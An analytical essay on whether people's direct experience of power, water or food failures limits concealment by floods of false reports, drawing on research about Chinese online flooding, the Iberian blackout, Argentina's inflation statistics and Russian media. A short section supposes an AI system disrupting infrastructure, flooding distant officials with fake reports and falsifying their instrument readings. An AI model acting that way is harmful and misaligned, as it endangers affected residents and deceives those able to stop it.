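# Direct experience of outages as a limit on concealment by noise

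## The argument and where it comes up

Concealment by noise means hiding an event by burying or discrediting true reports of it rather than blocking them. The noise consists of fabricated or irrelevant reports, and can include false claims that a city has power as well as false claims that it has none. Failures of electricity, water or food supply seem hard to hide this way because the people who suffer them find out for themselves. How much that protects them depends largely on people elsewhere.

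In a hypothetical case, a town loses its electricity during the night. The residents know because the switches don't work and their freezers have begun to drip. About 500 km away, a minister who could send generators is reading posts about the town. Many say that it is dark. Others, from accounts that look just as local, say that the power came back at six or that the photographs are from a storm years ago. Nobody has blocked the true reports, but the minister waits for confirmation because the posts conflict.

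The case for thinking that such a flood of posts must fail is short enough to set out in full:

1. People whose supply has failed know it from direct experience, that is, from their own tap, switch, shop or body.
2. No quantity of fabricated reports can persuade them otherwise.
3. Noise can therefore mislead only a distant audience: people outside the affected area, who know of the outage through reports or instruments alone.
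4. So the attempt to conceal the outage fails.

The first two premises are factual claims and need evidence. If they are true, then almost by definition only distant audiences can be deceived, since everyone is either inside the affected area or outside it. To conclude that the concealment fails, one must also assume that the people who know about the outage are the people who can do something about it. People who make the argument seldom state this assumption.

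The people who experience an outage are sometimes the ones who can respond to it. A town with its own power station and repair crew can ignore what a ministry believes, and a blackout in the capital affects the minister directly. But often the spare transformers, food stocks and relief budget are elsewhere, as is the authority to stop whatever is causing the failure. Anyone hiding the outage then only needs to keep a distant audience unsure for long enough. The strength of the argument also depends on what "conceal" means. Nobody can conceal an outage from a town that is sitting through it, so the argument is sound but fairly trivial if concealment means keeping everybody ignorant. If it means keeping those who could act ignorant for a time, the argument shows only that the deception has to work on people outside the affected area. The difference between what people in the affected area know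 and what a distant audience believes is the geographic gap, and the argument doesn't establish how wide it gets or how long it lasts.

### Noise, censorship and falsified data

Noise is one of several ways to keep a distant audience ignorant, and direct experience affects each differently. Censorship in the narrow sense removes or blocks true reports, or frightens people out of sending them. Falsifying official data leaves those reports in place but puts a wrong figure into a source that others treat as authoritative, as when a utility records 400 households without water and the true number is 40,000. People without official standing or the power to delete reports can still create noise, by publishing so much material, or such contradictory material, that readers cannot find the true reports or do not trust them.

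The best-known account of how governments use noise is *Censored* (2018), a study of the Chinese internet by the political scientist Margaret Roberts. She uses "censorship" broadly and divides it into fear, friction and flooding. Fear works through punishment, so people must know what is forbidden. Friction makes information slower or more awkward to reach. Flooding, as she explained to Chen (2020) in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, is a coordinated effort to spread information that distracts from ongoing events. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of later research, mainly distinguishes suppressing information from producing it. She classes flooding as production but grants that it can suppress a story without removing any of it.

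Roberts argues that distraction works even when people could still find the true posts, because most people are busy and not especially interested in politics, so a little added difficulty has a large effect. Her doctoral dissertation, Roberts (2014), *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, gives an example of friction. After the Chinese government began to throttle Google's services in 2010, the company's share of the country's search market fell from almost a quarter to 3 per cent in three years, although a patient user could still reach it. Flooding also arouses less suspicion than visible censorship, because contradictory posts about a blackout look like the usual confusion. People can see from visible censorship that the government has something to hide, and, as Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, it can draw them towards the banned material.

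The strongest evidence that a state has done this on a large scale comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Using leaked emails to and from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people, they identified 43,757 posts that people had written at the government's direction while posing as ordinary citizens. From these they extrapolated a national total of about 448 million posts a year, through a long chain of inference that they partly checked with a survey of suspected authors. Almost none of the posts argued with critics or defended a policy. Most were cheerleading, and they came in coordinated bursts, which fits an aim of drawing attention away from events that might lead to street protests.

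This matters for the second premise, which treats noise as an attempt to persuade. A woman with a dry tap cannot be persuaded that her water is running, and the writers in Zhanggong changed the subject rather than make that kind of claim. A reader who lives far from the outage can lose track of it without believing anything false.

The Chinese case is good evidence that a government can produce noise in bulk, but much weaker evidence that noise can mislead a government. The posts were aimed at the general public. A casual reader may give up when a page loads slowly, but a minister has to find things out as part of the job. Roberts stresses to Chen that the central government needs accurate reports from the localities to govern, and she counts it an advantage of friction and flooding that they let such reports through.

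Roberts's work also supports the argument in one respect. She told Chen that porous methods such as flooding tend to fail in a crisis, because people dig deeper when their own safety is at stake, and she reports that more people in China circumvented censorship during the COVID-19 pandemic. Her later review article, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), argues that resilience depends on awareness of the censorship, an incentive to seek information out and the resources to get around the obstacles. People in a blacked-out town have a strong incentive to search but may have no working phone, while readers in another region usually have the devices they need but no pressing reason to look. If Roberts is right about what makes people search, a geographic gap is to be expected, at least among the general public.

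Roberts's dissertation also argues that information is easiest to control when only a few groups can collect it, and that rivalry between those groups tends to let it out. The fact of an outage is very hard to monopolise because every affected household observes it. But a utility or a ministry may be the only body that knows how many households are affected, the cause and the likely date of repair, and people cannot tell from their own loss of power whether an official total is false. Direct experience is therefore a better defence against noise about whether the power is off than against an official lie about how widespread the outage is.

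### The liar's dividend

Noise can also harm true reports without competing with them. Once people know that fabricated reports are common, anyone embarrassed by a true report can call it fabricated. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. They describe two ways of using synthetic audio and video, or the public's awareness of them, to deny the truth. A liar can produce altered footage that seems to refute an accusation, but risks having the forgery exposed. A liar can also simply denounce the genuine footage as fake. The dividend comes from this second method, and it grows as the public learns more about deep fakes, because warnings about forged recordings also lead people to doubt real ones.

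In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Such a denial could work only on people who had not been there, because those who had experienced the violence would have given it little weight.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) were the first to test the idea experimentally, in *The Liar's Dividend*, which cites the Dastis case. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in total. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing statement. The scandals involved four politicians, two from each party, who were no longer active. All five experiments presented scandals as text, though in two of them some participants watched a video instead. In four of the experiments, participants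 then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

The dismissal worked against text stories. Pooled across the experiments, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations with the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 with the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a dismissal. It mostly failed against video, where only one of four tests showed an effect, a rise of 0.14 standard deviations for the attack on opponents in a survey held just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues concede that part of the contrast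 may come from the wording. In the video condition, the politician had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, a bolder claim than saying that a written story is untrue.

A voter can support a politician they believe guilty, but a relief official in an outage has to decide whether a report is true, so belief matters more here than support. The results on belief are less consistent. The early experiments used an ambiguous question and found no significant effect. The fifth used a plainer one, whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the participants who saw no response, 44 per cent believed it, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who saw the two dismissals. In the remaining experiment, the appeal to uncertainty won more support than an apology, but Schiff and colleagues could not show that it beat a flat denial with no mention of misinformation, which may always have worked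 about as well.

Newer work casts some doubt on the protection that video seemed to offer. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German participants genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to judge the video manipulated. Comparing the lie with an apology makes it look more effective than comparing it with silence would, because an apology confirms the drunkenness. Most of the participants were also students.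 But they did not know the politicians or the incidents, while Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to those who saw them. An official looking at footage of an unlit street in a town he has never visited is in a position closer to that of the German participants.

The participants in these experiments were all a distant audience who had not heard the remarks in person and could check them only by weighing one report against another. The experiments therefore do not test the first two premises. They do show that a bare denial can shift the judgement of people in the minister's position, though only modestly and on a question where little depended on getting the answer right.

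### Why people ask this about AI

Someone could have made this whole argument to a wartime propaganda ministry. It has come up again because of scenarios in which an AI system disrupts infrastructure and produces large numbers of convincing false reports about the disruption.

Experienced people take the first half of such a scenario seriously. For Axios' *The Big One*, seven former officials and security experts described the AI-enabled cyberattacks that worry them most, and several pointed to electricity and water. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, feared that AI tools would help an adversary cut the power and perhaps disable the backup systems too. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, raised the possibility of an accident in which a state that has already broken into systems critical to food and water supplies loses control of an AI agent, which then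 causes an outage that nobody ordered. These are informed worries, not estimates of likelihood, and neither man was talking about false reports.

For the second half, the main change is that generative models have made text and images cheap to produce in bulk. The Chinese operation needed people to write its posts, more than a million a day if the national estimate is right. A model can write each post in a different voice and mention a different street.

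AI does not make a dry tap look wet, so residents are as hard to fool about an outage as they ever were. But if the cause is a system running in a data centre in another region or country, the people who can stop it are almost certainly far away and don't experience the outage themselves. In the harsher versions of the scenario, the system also falsifies their instrument readings.

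## What losing power, water or food does and does not tell a person

The argument from direct experience treats knowledge of an outage as one thing, which a person either has or lacks. But somebody whose lights have just gone out has at least five questions:

1. Is it happening here?
2. How far does it extend?
3. What caused it?
4. How long will it last?
5. What should I do?

A resident whose lights go out can check whether her home has lost power by trying another switch. To learn the outage's extent, cause and likely duration, and how to respond, she needs other people, and a fabricated report can mislead her about these much as it can mislead a reader in another country. The claim that noise works only on a distant audience is therefore true of whether an outage is happening, but not of most of what people want to know about it. Residents' mistakes can also help conceal an outage, because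 the true reports come from them. A woman who thinks she has blown a fuse does not call the utility, and a town that blames saboteurs may ask for soldiers instead of the engineers it needs.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a Monday afternoon, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that both countries lost 100 per cent of national load, and that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The case is a good test of what direct experience teaches, because almost everyone on the peninsula experienced the outage at the same time.

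Over the next two days, Spain's state polling institute, CIS, telephoned 1,752 adults on the Spanish mainland for its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), using random landline and mobile numbers with quotas for sex and age. Interviewers first asked people where they had been when the power failed, and nobody said they could not remember. This gives about as much support as a survey can to the premise that people know when their own supply has failed. People differed on how much the blackout had affected them personally, with 52.4 per cent saying "a lot" or "quite a lot", 33.4 per cent "a little" and 12.8 per cent "not at all".

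The same people had little evidence about the cause. When interviewers asked what they thought it was, given what they knew so far, 46.2 per cent said an accident or a failure of the electrical system, 26.6 per cent said a deliberate act by someone, "such as a cyberattack", and 15.9 per cent did not know. Some of the 26.6 per cent may have taken the idea from the question, which offered them the example, but it was a reasonable guess. Ara's *CIS verdict on the blackout* (2025) reported on 3 May that the government had one group investigating the electrical system and another investigating cybersecurity, although Beatriz Corredor, president of the grid operator Red Eléctrica, had ruled out an attack. The quarter of people on the mainland who suspected a deliberate act could have done so without reading any fabricated posts.

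CIS also asked whether the government had given enough information during the day, and 59.6 per cent said it had not. Of those 1,044 people, 38.4 per cent mainly wanted to hear more about the causes, 26.3 per cent wanted to hear more about when the power would return, and 24.1 per cent wanted the government to have appeared sooner.

As phone and internet service failed too, 62.1 per cent of respondents turned to the radio at some point. More than half of these listeners first heard a broadcast over an hour after the blackout began, so only about a quarter of the whole sample had heard any radio news within the first hour. CIS asked listeners to rate the information from the station they had listened to longest, but not whether they trusted it, and 38.8 per cent called it very good and 50.4 per cent good. The institute's English summary, *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*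 (2025), reports this as 89.2 per cent of citizens rating the radio "very positively", but that figure excludes the third of the sample who never listened and combines the "good" and "very good" ratings. The broadcasts could not have told listeners the cause of the blackout, because nobody had yet established it, but most listeners still rated the information as good or very good.

### False accounts of the cause

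Eleven weeks later, on 15 July 2025, Climate Action Against Disinformation's *Iberian Blackout Polling* surveyed 1,200 people in Spain, who had lived through the blackout, and 1,200 in the UK, who had not. The campaign coalition used the survey platform Pollfish and weighted the answers by age, gender, education and past vote. Respondents could tick every factor on a list that they believed had contributed to the blackout, or choose "none of the above" or "don't know". In Spain 70 per cent ticked at least one factor that the coalition counts as false, compared with 60 per cent in the UK.

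The coalition compiled its list of false causes eight months before the official investigation ended, so the list needs to be checked against the investigation's findings. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 specialists working under ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, found a combination of causes, most of them related to voltage.

| Factor | Spain | UK | In the panel's findings |
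|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lacked dynamic voltage capacity | 43% | 30% | Yes, in substance |
| Grid relied too much on renewable energy | 36% | 22% | Not in those terms, but see below |
| Experiment on the grid gone wrong | 10–20% | 10–20% | No |
| Cyberattack | 10–20% | 10–20% | No |
| Spanish government testing population control | 14% | 6% | No |
| Rare atmospheric phenomenon | 7% | 20% | No |
| Don't know | 8% | about 33% | |

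The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. On the day of the blackout, grid operators' steps to calm oscillations left transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage support that the rules required. Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 about 58 per cent of that capacity was in use.

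Then generators began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. Each one stopped absorbing reactive power as it disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and tripped others. Three groups of plants, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected in the 20 seconds before 12:33:17. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied, could not stop this kind of collapse. A person in a flat in Seville saw only that the lights went out, as they would have in a cyberattack.

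"Over-reliance on renewable energy", the item people ticked most on the coalition's list, is also the hardest to mark right or wrong. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The panel did not conclude that Spain had too much wind and solar power, but it counted the way those plants operated as one of several factors, and almost all the plants in the first three groups to disconnect were wind or solar. A respondent who half remembered this and ticked the item was wrong about the remedy but less wrong about the event. Without that item, the 70 per cent would certainly shrink, but it would still include a good many people who ticked other false causes.

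The category "believed a false narrative" includes people who also ticked the right answer. If 60 per cent of the British sample ticked something false and a third did not know, at most 7 per cent can have ticked only the voltage explanation. Since 30 per cent ticked it in total, at least three-quarters of them must also have ticked a false cause. The same calculation for Spain gives about half. People were filling in a checklist about an event that engineers took 11 months to explain, and many ticked whatever sounded possible.

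Climate Action Against Disinformation has an interest in the poll's result. Its press release, *Majorities of the Spanish and UK Public Exposed to Climate Disinformation*, describes the coalition as a body of more than 50 climate and anti-disinformation organisations and uses the poll to argue for legal duties on social media companies. The headline is about exposure, but the poll measured belief, and a person can guess "cyberattack" without having seen any disinformation.

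The difference between the two national figures is not evidence that living through the blackout made people slightly more credulous. The Spanish had also had weeks of domestic news and party argument about it, and far fewer of them said that they did not know. If the don't-knows are set aside, the order reverses, with about nine in ten of the remaining British respondents ticking something false, against about three in four of the Spanish. Politics affected the answers in both countries. Half of those who intended to vote for Vox, on the Spanish far right, blamed renewables, as did 38 per cent of Reform UK's supporters, who had kept their power throughout. A better test would compare mainland Spaniards with people in the Canary and Balearic Islands, who have the same language and government and much of the same news, but did not lose power. CIS left the islands out of its survey because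 they were unaffected. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safe to conclude only that living through the blackout did not stop many people from getting its cause wrong.

### How each supply fails

Electricity is the supply that best fits the argument. It fails at a particular moment and everyone in the room notices.

A dry tap is nearly as obvious as a power cut, although a roof tank may supply a building for hours before anyone notices. Contaminated water can look, smell and taste normal, as water containing lead did in many homes in Flint, Michigan. An infection from bad water may take days to cause symptoms, which then resemble food poisoning. People also commonly mistake harmless water for contaminated water, since it may run brown after work on a pipe. A person drinking contaminated water can therefore be wrong even about whether anything is wrong where they live. To find out,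 they need a laboratory result, which someone can forge, withhold or call fake, like any other report. The first premise of the argument is therefore false for this kind of failure.

The right response to contaminated water also depends on the contaminant. Boiling kills most microbes but does not remove lead. If the problem is lead, a resident who knows only that the water is bad may trust a confident post telling everyone to boil it and continue exposing her children to lead.

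A food shortage seldom starts at a particular moment. Prices rise gradually and gaps appear on the shelves, but each shopper sees only the shops she uses, and she can attribute a missing brand of rice to a late delivery. Households with little money feel the shortage first, because higher prices leave them unable to afford enough food while the shops are still full, and they may mistake it for a bad month of their own. Food may have been short for weeks before shoppers across a region agree that it is.

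Unlike a blackout, an empty shelf can also be the result of a false report. It may mean that deliveries have stopped, or that customers read that deliveries would stop and bought everything that morning. The next customer sees that the shelf really is empty and takes this as confirmation of the report.

### When only some households lose supply

The Iberian blackout was total, so people who went outside soon learned that their neighbours had lost power too. Partial outages are harder for the people affected to recognise. Suppose that 2 per cent of the homes in a city of 500,000 households lose power, which is 10,000 homes. If all of them are in one district, everyone there sees dark windows on every side. If they are scattered at random, a resident who can see ten other homes has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of finding them all lit. About 8,000 of the 10,000 households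 would then see no sign that anyone else had lost power, and might reasonably call an electrician.

Electrical faults usually affect the area served by one cable or substation, so real power cuts are more like the loss of a single district than a random scatter. Water problems can be much more scattered. Lead often enters from the pipe that serves one building, so two houses side by side may have very different water.

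Deliberate cuts can also affect some streets and spare others. IBTimes UK's *UK Blackout Rumours Debunked* describes Britain's emergency plan for rationing electricity, under which officials would announce cuts by block letters linked to postcodes. A household that missed the announcement could lose power while the next street, under another letter, kept it, and the household would have to guess why.

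People who lose power know that it is off but often not why, and their guesses are not always charitable. Qianlong's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (July 2026), a list of disaster rumours with official corrections on a Beijing news site, addressed the complaint that the power company cuts people off whenever it likes. According to the correction, the company turns off supply in flooded areas to prevent electrocution, and power returns at different times because the damage differs from place to place. That explanation is sensible, but the complaint is also to be expected from people who are still without power when the lights across the road come back on.

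The same list deserves some caution as evidence of what is false. It also includes a man's post saying that a tornado in the city of Ezhou had killed eight people. The stated reason for rejecting the post was that no official body had verified the claim. The police punished him, although the tornado itself was real. Where the authorities treat "unconfirmed" as "untrue", a true report of how far a disaster extends could be listed alongside invented ones.

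### Forecasts and instructions

Direct experience of an outage helps people least in judging claims about what will happen next. During the power cuts in Ukraine in 2026, Telegram channels spread a statement, attributed to the grid operator Ukrenergo, that the electricity might never come back. 24 Kanal's *Світло може не з'явитись взагалі* reported that Ukrenergo denied making the statement and described the situation as difficult but under control, with scheduled cuts in every region and emergency cuts in some. Readers of the fake statement knew their power was off, but they could not tell from that whether it would return that evening, and sitting in the dark may have made it easier to believe that it never would.

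A false forecast of an outage can also deceive people whose supply is working. In the summer of 2026, amid typhoons and floods, false videos about power cuts set off panic buying of emergency supplies in parts of China. Outlook India's *How AI deepfakes are complicating disaster response in China* and Mediafax's *Cum alimentează inteligența artificială haosul în timpul dezastrelor naturale* both relay a BBC report, but they describe the videos differently. Outlook India writes that the videos claimed "widespread power outages", which could refer to outages already under way somewhere. Mediafax, a Romanian agency, writes that they announced power cuts, which suggests a warning. The difference matters little to viewers who still have power, because they can check neither an outage in the next province nor one predicted for Friday.

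Instructions are as easy to fake as warnings. In the same season, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors*, a man in Shenzhen used AI to doctor official typhoon safety notices, and another in Guangdong Province made false notices that schools and workplaces had closed. Neither case concerned electricity, but living in a flooded street doesn't help a family check whether an order to close the school is real. The Chinese state-owned newspaper reports that the Shenzhen notices disrupted disaster relief but doesn't explain how. The motive was apparently attention. Huang Zhihua, a police official in Zhejiang Province quoted by Mediafax, says that people who make such material use disasters to win followers. None of these people seems to have been hiding an outage, so the cases show how readily noise about supplies arises even when no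 one is trying to conceal anything.

In the clearest example of a false forecast, posts in the Philippines predicted that Metro Cebu, the urban area around Cebu City, would have rotating power cuts for up to six months because of the crisis in the Middle East. SunStar's *Electric co. misalikway sa fake news nga mikatap* reports that one Facebook post had more than 178,000 views, and that people bought power banks, generators and solar lights. One commenter claimed to have bought seven generators and eight solar panels, and a resident's mother built a wood-burning stove in case her rice cooker stopped working. The two local utilities said that supply was stable. They suspected that some of the posts were meant to sell solar lights and generators, according to SunStar's *False alarms and panic buying*. The scale of the buying is uncertain, because that article, in English, reports thousands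 of residents rushing to buy, while the Cebuano report mentions only "some".

A prediction of rotating power cuts is particularly hard to disprove from home. If the power is on, it may be another district's turn, and any ordinary fault in the following weeks will look like the start of the cuts. Even a dated forecast, such as the fake National Grid notice of a nationwide British blackout on 19 November 2026, can be tested only on the day, after people have spent their money.

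People can check in advance whether the forecast is plausible. A similar warning spread from a Facebook page in Davao, on the Philippine island of Mindanao, on 20 March 2026, and people had shared it 5,852 times by mid-April. MindaNews looked for an announcement from the local utility and found none (*Viral Facebook post warning the public of mass brownout is misleading*, 2026). It then compared the national grid operator's figures for the island's available generating capacity, 3,625 megawatts, and peak demand, 2,653 megawatts, which made a long shortage unlikely. A Davao resident deciding whether to buy a generator still had to trust either the post or the operator's figures.

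## Whether people can be talked out of what they experience

The second premise of the argument is that no number of fabricated reports can persuade people that their supply is working when it is not. Testing this directly would require lying to people about their own taps. Argentina's government did something similar from 2007 to 2015, when it published inflation figures that were far too low, although almost everyone could compare them with prices in the shops.

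### Argentina's inflation figures

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes the affair at INDEC, Argentina's national statistics office. In February 2007, with inflation above 10 per cent for a second year, the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. The reported monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. INDEC employees told the public what had happened, and others began publishing their own measures. PriceStats, an American company, used prices from retailers' websites, and several provinces continued to produce their own indices. When the government fined economists for publishing estimates, opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of those estimates instead. Cavallo co-founded the academic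 project connected to PriceStats, but the other indices gave similar results by different methods. On average they put inflation about 10 percentage points above the official rate.

Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires had started a monthly survey of households' inflation expectations in August 2006, so there are figures from before and after the government stepped in. The median expectation soon diverged from the official rate and followed the unofficial ones. Most Argentines evidently did not believe the government on a matter that affected their daily lives. The survey cannot show whether they ignored the official figures or still learned something from them by correcting for the bias.

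Cavallo and colleagues set out how a Bayesian reader, meaning one who revises beliefs in proportion to the strength of the evidence, would make the correction. With invented numbers, the steps are:

1. She starts with an estimate of inflation, say 28 per cent, and an estimate of the official bias, say 10 points too low.
2. The government publishes a rate of 10 per cent. She adds back the 10 points and treats it as 20.
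3. She averages this with her starting estimate and with any other evidence, giving more weight to whatever she considers more precise. Suppose an unofficial index stands at 24 per cent, and she gives weights of 0.4 to her starting estimate, 0.4 to the unofficial index and 0.2 to the corrected official rate. Her new estimate is 0.4 × 28 + 0.4 × 24 + 0.2 × 20, or 24.8 per cent.
4. She then revises her estimate of the bias. The official rate was 14 points below the unofficial index and 18 below her own starting estimate, so the government is probably understating inflation by more than 10 points.

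The third step is π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂)π₀ + ω₁u + ω₂(o − b₀), where π₀ and π₁ are her old and new estimates of inflation, u is the unofficial figure, o is the official one, b₀ is the bias she expects (−10 in the example), and ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights. In this model, u can also be a shopper's own memory of prices. The more precise u is, the closer ω₁ comes to 1 and the less weight her old estimate and the official figure get. A light switch that does nothing is about as precise as evidence gets, so for a plain power cut the formula gives reports almost no weight, which is consistent with the second premise.

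Cavallo and colleagues added an experiment to an online opinion poll in December 2012 to test whether Argentines made this correction. Of the 3,138 respondents, 750 received no information. The others read one sentence saying that annual inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 per cent, according to either an official or an unofficial source. All six versions were true, because official and private bodies each published several measures that could be described as an inflation rate. Respondents then estimated inflation over the previous 12 months, and those who had received no information gave an average estimate of 28.3 per cent.

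| Rate in the message | Mean estimate, official source | Mean estimate, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

In the table, an official figure of 10 per cent had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 20, and an official 20 nearly the same as an unofficial 30. The differences, 0.3 and 1.2 points, were not statistically significant. People neither ignored official figures, which would have made the three estimates in the middle column about equal, nor trusted them as much as unofficial ones, which would have made the two columns match. They answered as people would if they thought the government was subtracting about 10 points from the true figure. The consumer price index stood at about 10 per cent at the time, and the respondents who read that figure gave almost the same estimate as those who read nothing.

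Some of this movement probably had little to do with belief. Ricardo Reis, one of two economists whose comments were published with the paper, points out that any number in a question tends to pull answers towards it. Cavallo and colleagues accept, based on their earlier work, that only about half of the reaction in such experiments is genuine. Reis adds that the results would also fit people correcting the official rate in other ways, such as multiplying it instead of adding to it. The sample was also unrepresentative. Only 24 per cent of it had voted for President Cristina Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54 per cent of the electorate, and 61 per cent had a college degree or similar, compared with 16 per cent of the population. Reweighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but the poll still reached few of the people most likely to trust the government.

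The correction was also easy to make, because the government lied in one direction and by a fairly steady amount. Many fabricated reports that err in both directions give a reader no consistent bias to correct for. Stefan Nagel, the other commentator, notes that even a steady bias leaves people less certain about inflation, and that adding a random element would make them less certain still.

The lies may also have made people less willing to believe good news. Between September 2008 and July 2009 the unofficial inflation rate fell by 13 points, but households' expectations fell by only 7. In the experiment, raising the unofficial figure from 20 to 30 per cent moved estimates more than twice as far as raising it from 10 to 20. Cavallo and colleagues suspect that people had learned from years of false low figures to distrust any low figure, whoever published it, though they have no experiment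 from before 2007 for comparison. If they are right, customers of a utility that has falsely announced the return of power may not believe its next announcement, even if it is true.

### How much of this was experience

Besides their own shopping, Argentines had rival figures in the newspapers and had heard INDEC's own staff describe the manipulation. Ecuadorians had no such warning when a software error made their published inflation rate wrong for 14 months. *Public Information and Inflation Expectations* (Carrillo and Emran, 2012) used the episode to show that the published rate plays an important part in what households expect prices to do. Seeing prices in shops every week was apparently not enough to protect Ecuadorians from a wrong figure that they had no reason to doubt.

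A supermarket survey in Buenos Aires helps to explain why. In 2013 the Argentine government froze the prices of hundreds of products, and Cavallo and colleagues sent interviewers to four branches of a large chain. The interviewers scanned shoppers' receipts and asked what each item cost now and what it had cost a year before. Price-controlled items had risen by 1.9 per cent on average and the others by 21.7 per cent, but shoppers remembered much the same increase for both. They knew roughly what they had just paid but got last year's price wrong. Nagel cautions that they might still have had a fair sense of how prices were moving overall. In an earlier paper, however, *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices* (2014), the same three economists found that people give such memories considerable weight even with official statistics in front of them.

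Inflation is therefore an imperfect stand-in for an outage. To notice it, a shopper has to compare current prices with those she remembers, while people can notice a power cut without remembering past conditions. Some supply failures are closer to inflation, such as a small monthly drop in water pressure or daily power cuts that lengthen from two hours to three. A confidently stated official figure can more easily mislead people about these changes.

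Argentina's bondholders knew that the government was understating inflation, but they still lost money. According to Nagel, the government had about $50 billion of outstanding debt that paid interest and principal in proportion to the official price index. Understating inflation by 10 points for a year saved it about $500 million in interest and $5 billion in principal. Cavallo and colleagues point out that its overall gain was smaller, because its own pension funds held most of the debt and new borrowing became much more expensive. By Nagel's rough calculation, the holder of a ten-year bond lost half of its value over the bond's life. The return investors demanded on top of official inflation rose from about 5 per cent in 2007 to nearly 15 per cent in 2008, which suggests they were allowing for a 10-point understatement. But the contract tied payments to the official index, so bondholders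 were paid too little even though they knew the index was wrong. A family with no running water is in a similar position if emergency deliveries go only to districts on an official list and theirs is left off.

### Shifting the blame

A government that cannot hide a problem can still argue about whose fault it is. In research published in 2019, the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal found this pattern in economic news on Channel One, a Russian state television channel. Rozenas described the work in *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, a Stats and Stories interview in which the interviewer put the dataset at more than 300,000 news reports over about 17 years. The researchers found no detectable censorship of bad economic news, although they had expected to find it and had built a statistical method to measure it. The channel reported bad news but usually blamed the world economy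 or foreign governments, especially that of the United States. It credited Vladimir Putin with 25 per cent of the good economic news, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rozenas thinks that the channel reports bad economic news because its viewers would know if it didn't. Somebody in a distant province can see that prices have gone up and that the neighbours cannot find work, but has no way of knowing whether there was a protest in St Petersburg. Russian state media do keep quiet about protests and about corruption. Rozenas infers his explanation from what the channel broadcast, and a method that detects no censorship could have missed some. Still, the channel had the power to hide bad news and seems not to have tried where viewers could check for themselves. A blackout confined to one region would be much more like the protest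 than like rising prices, because viewers elsewhere in Russia would not experience it.

Carlo Horz offers a theoretical reason for this restraint in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018). In his model, thinking critically takes effort, so people accept some claims at face value. The further a claim departs from what they already know, the more they stand to lose by wrongly believing it, and the harder they examine it. A propagandist therefore does best by exaggerating what the audience knows rather than contradicting it outright. People become more critical in a crisis because they have more to lose by being wrong, which fits Roberts's point about crises. Repression makes them less critical, because a person who must obey whatever the facts are gains little from working them out. The model has no data behind it, but it predicts that propagandists will not put much effort into denying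 an outage to the people experiencing it.

An older version of this idea comes from Zucker (1978), who proposed in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* that the news media influence opinion about an issue more when it is less "obtrusive", meaning that people have less direct contact with it, and when it has been prominent in the news for less time. Consistent with this, the study found that American network television news influenced national opinion about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but found no such effect for the cost of living or unemployment. This research is about which problems the public considers important, so it bears only indirectly on whether people will believe a false statement. Energy was among the unobtrusive issues. Energy policy is remote from most people until their own power fails, and it stays remote for everyone whose power is still on.

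Later evidence from Russia supports the same conclusion about what people believe. A study summarised in Poliscidata's *How Russians Perceive Economic Crises* matched more than 67,000 survey responses with regional figures for growth and unemployment. It found that Russians drew accurate information about the economy from their own lives despite propaganda. The weight they gave this information depended partly on how biased they thought the media were, so suspicion mattered in Russia as it had in Argentina.

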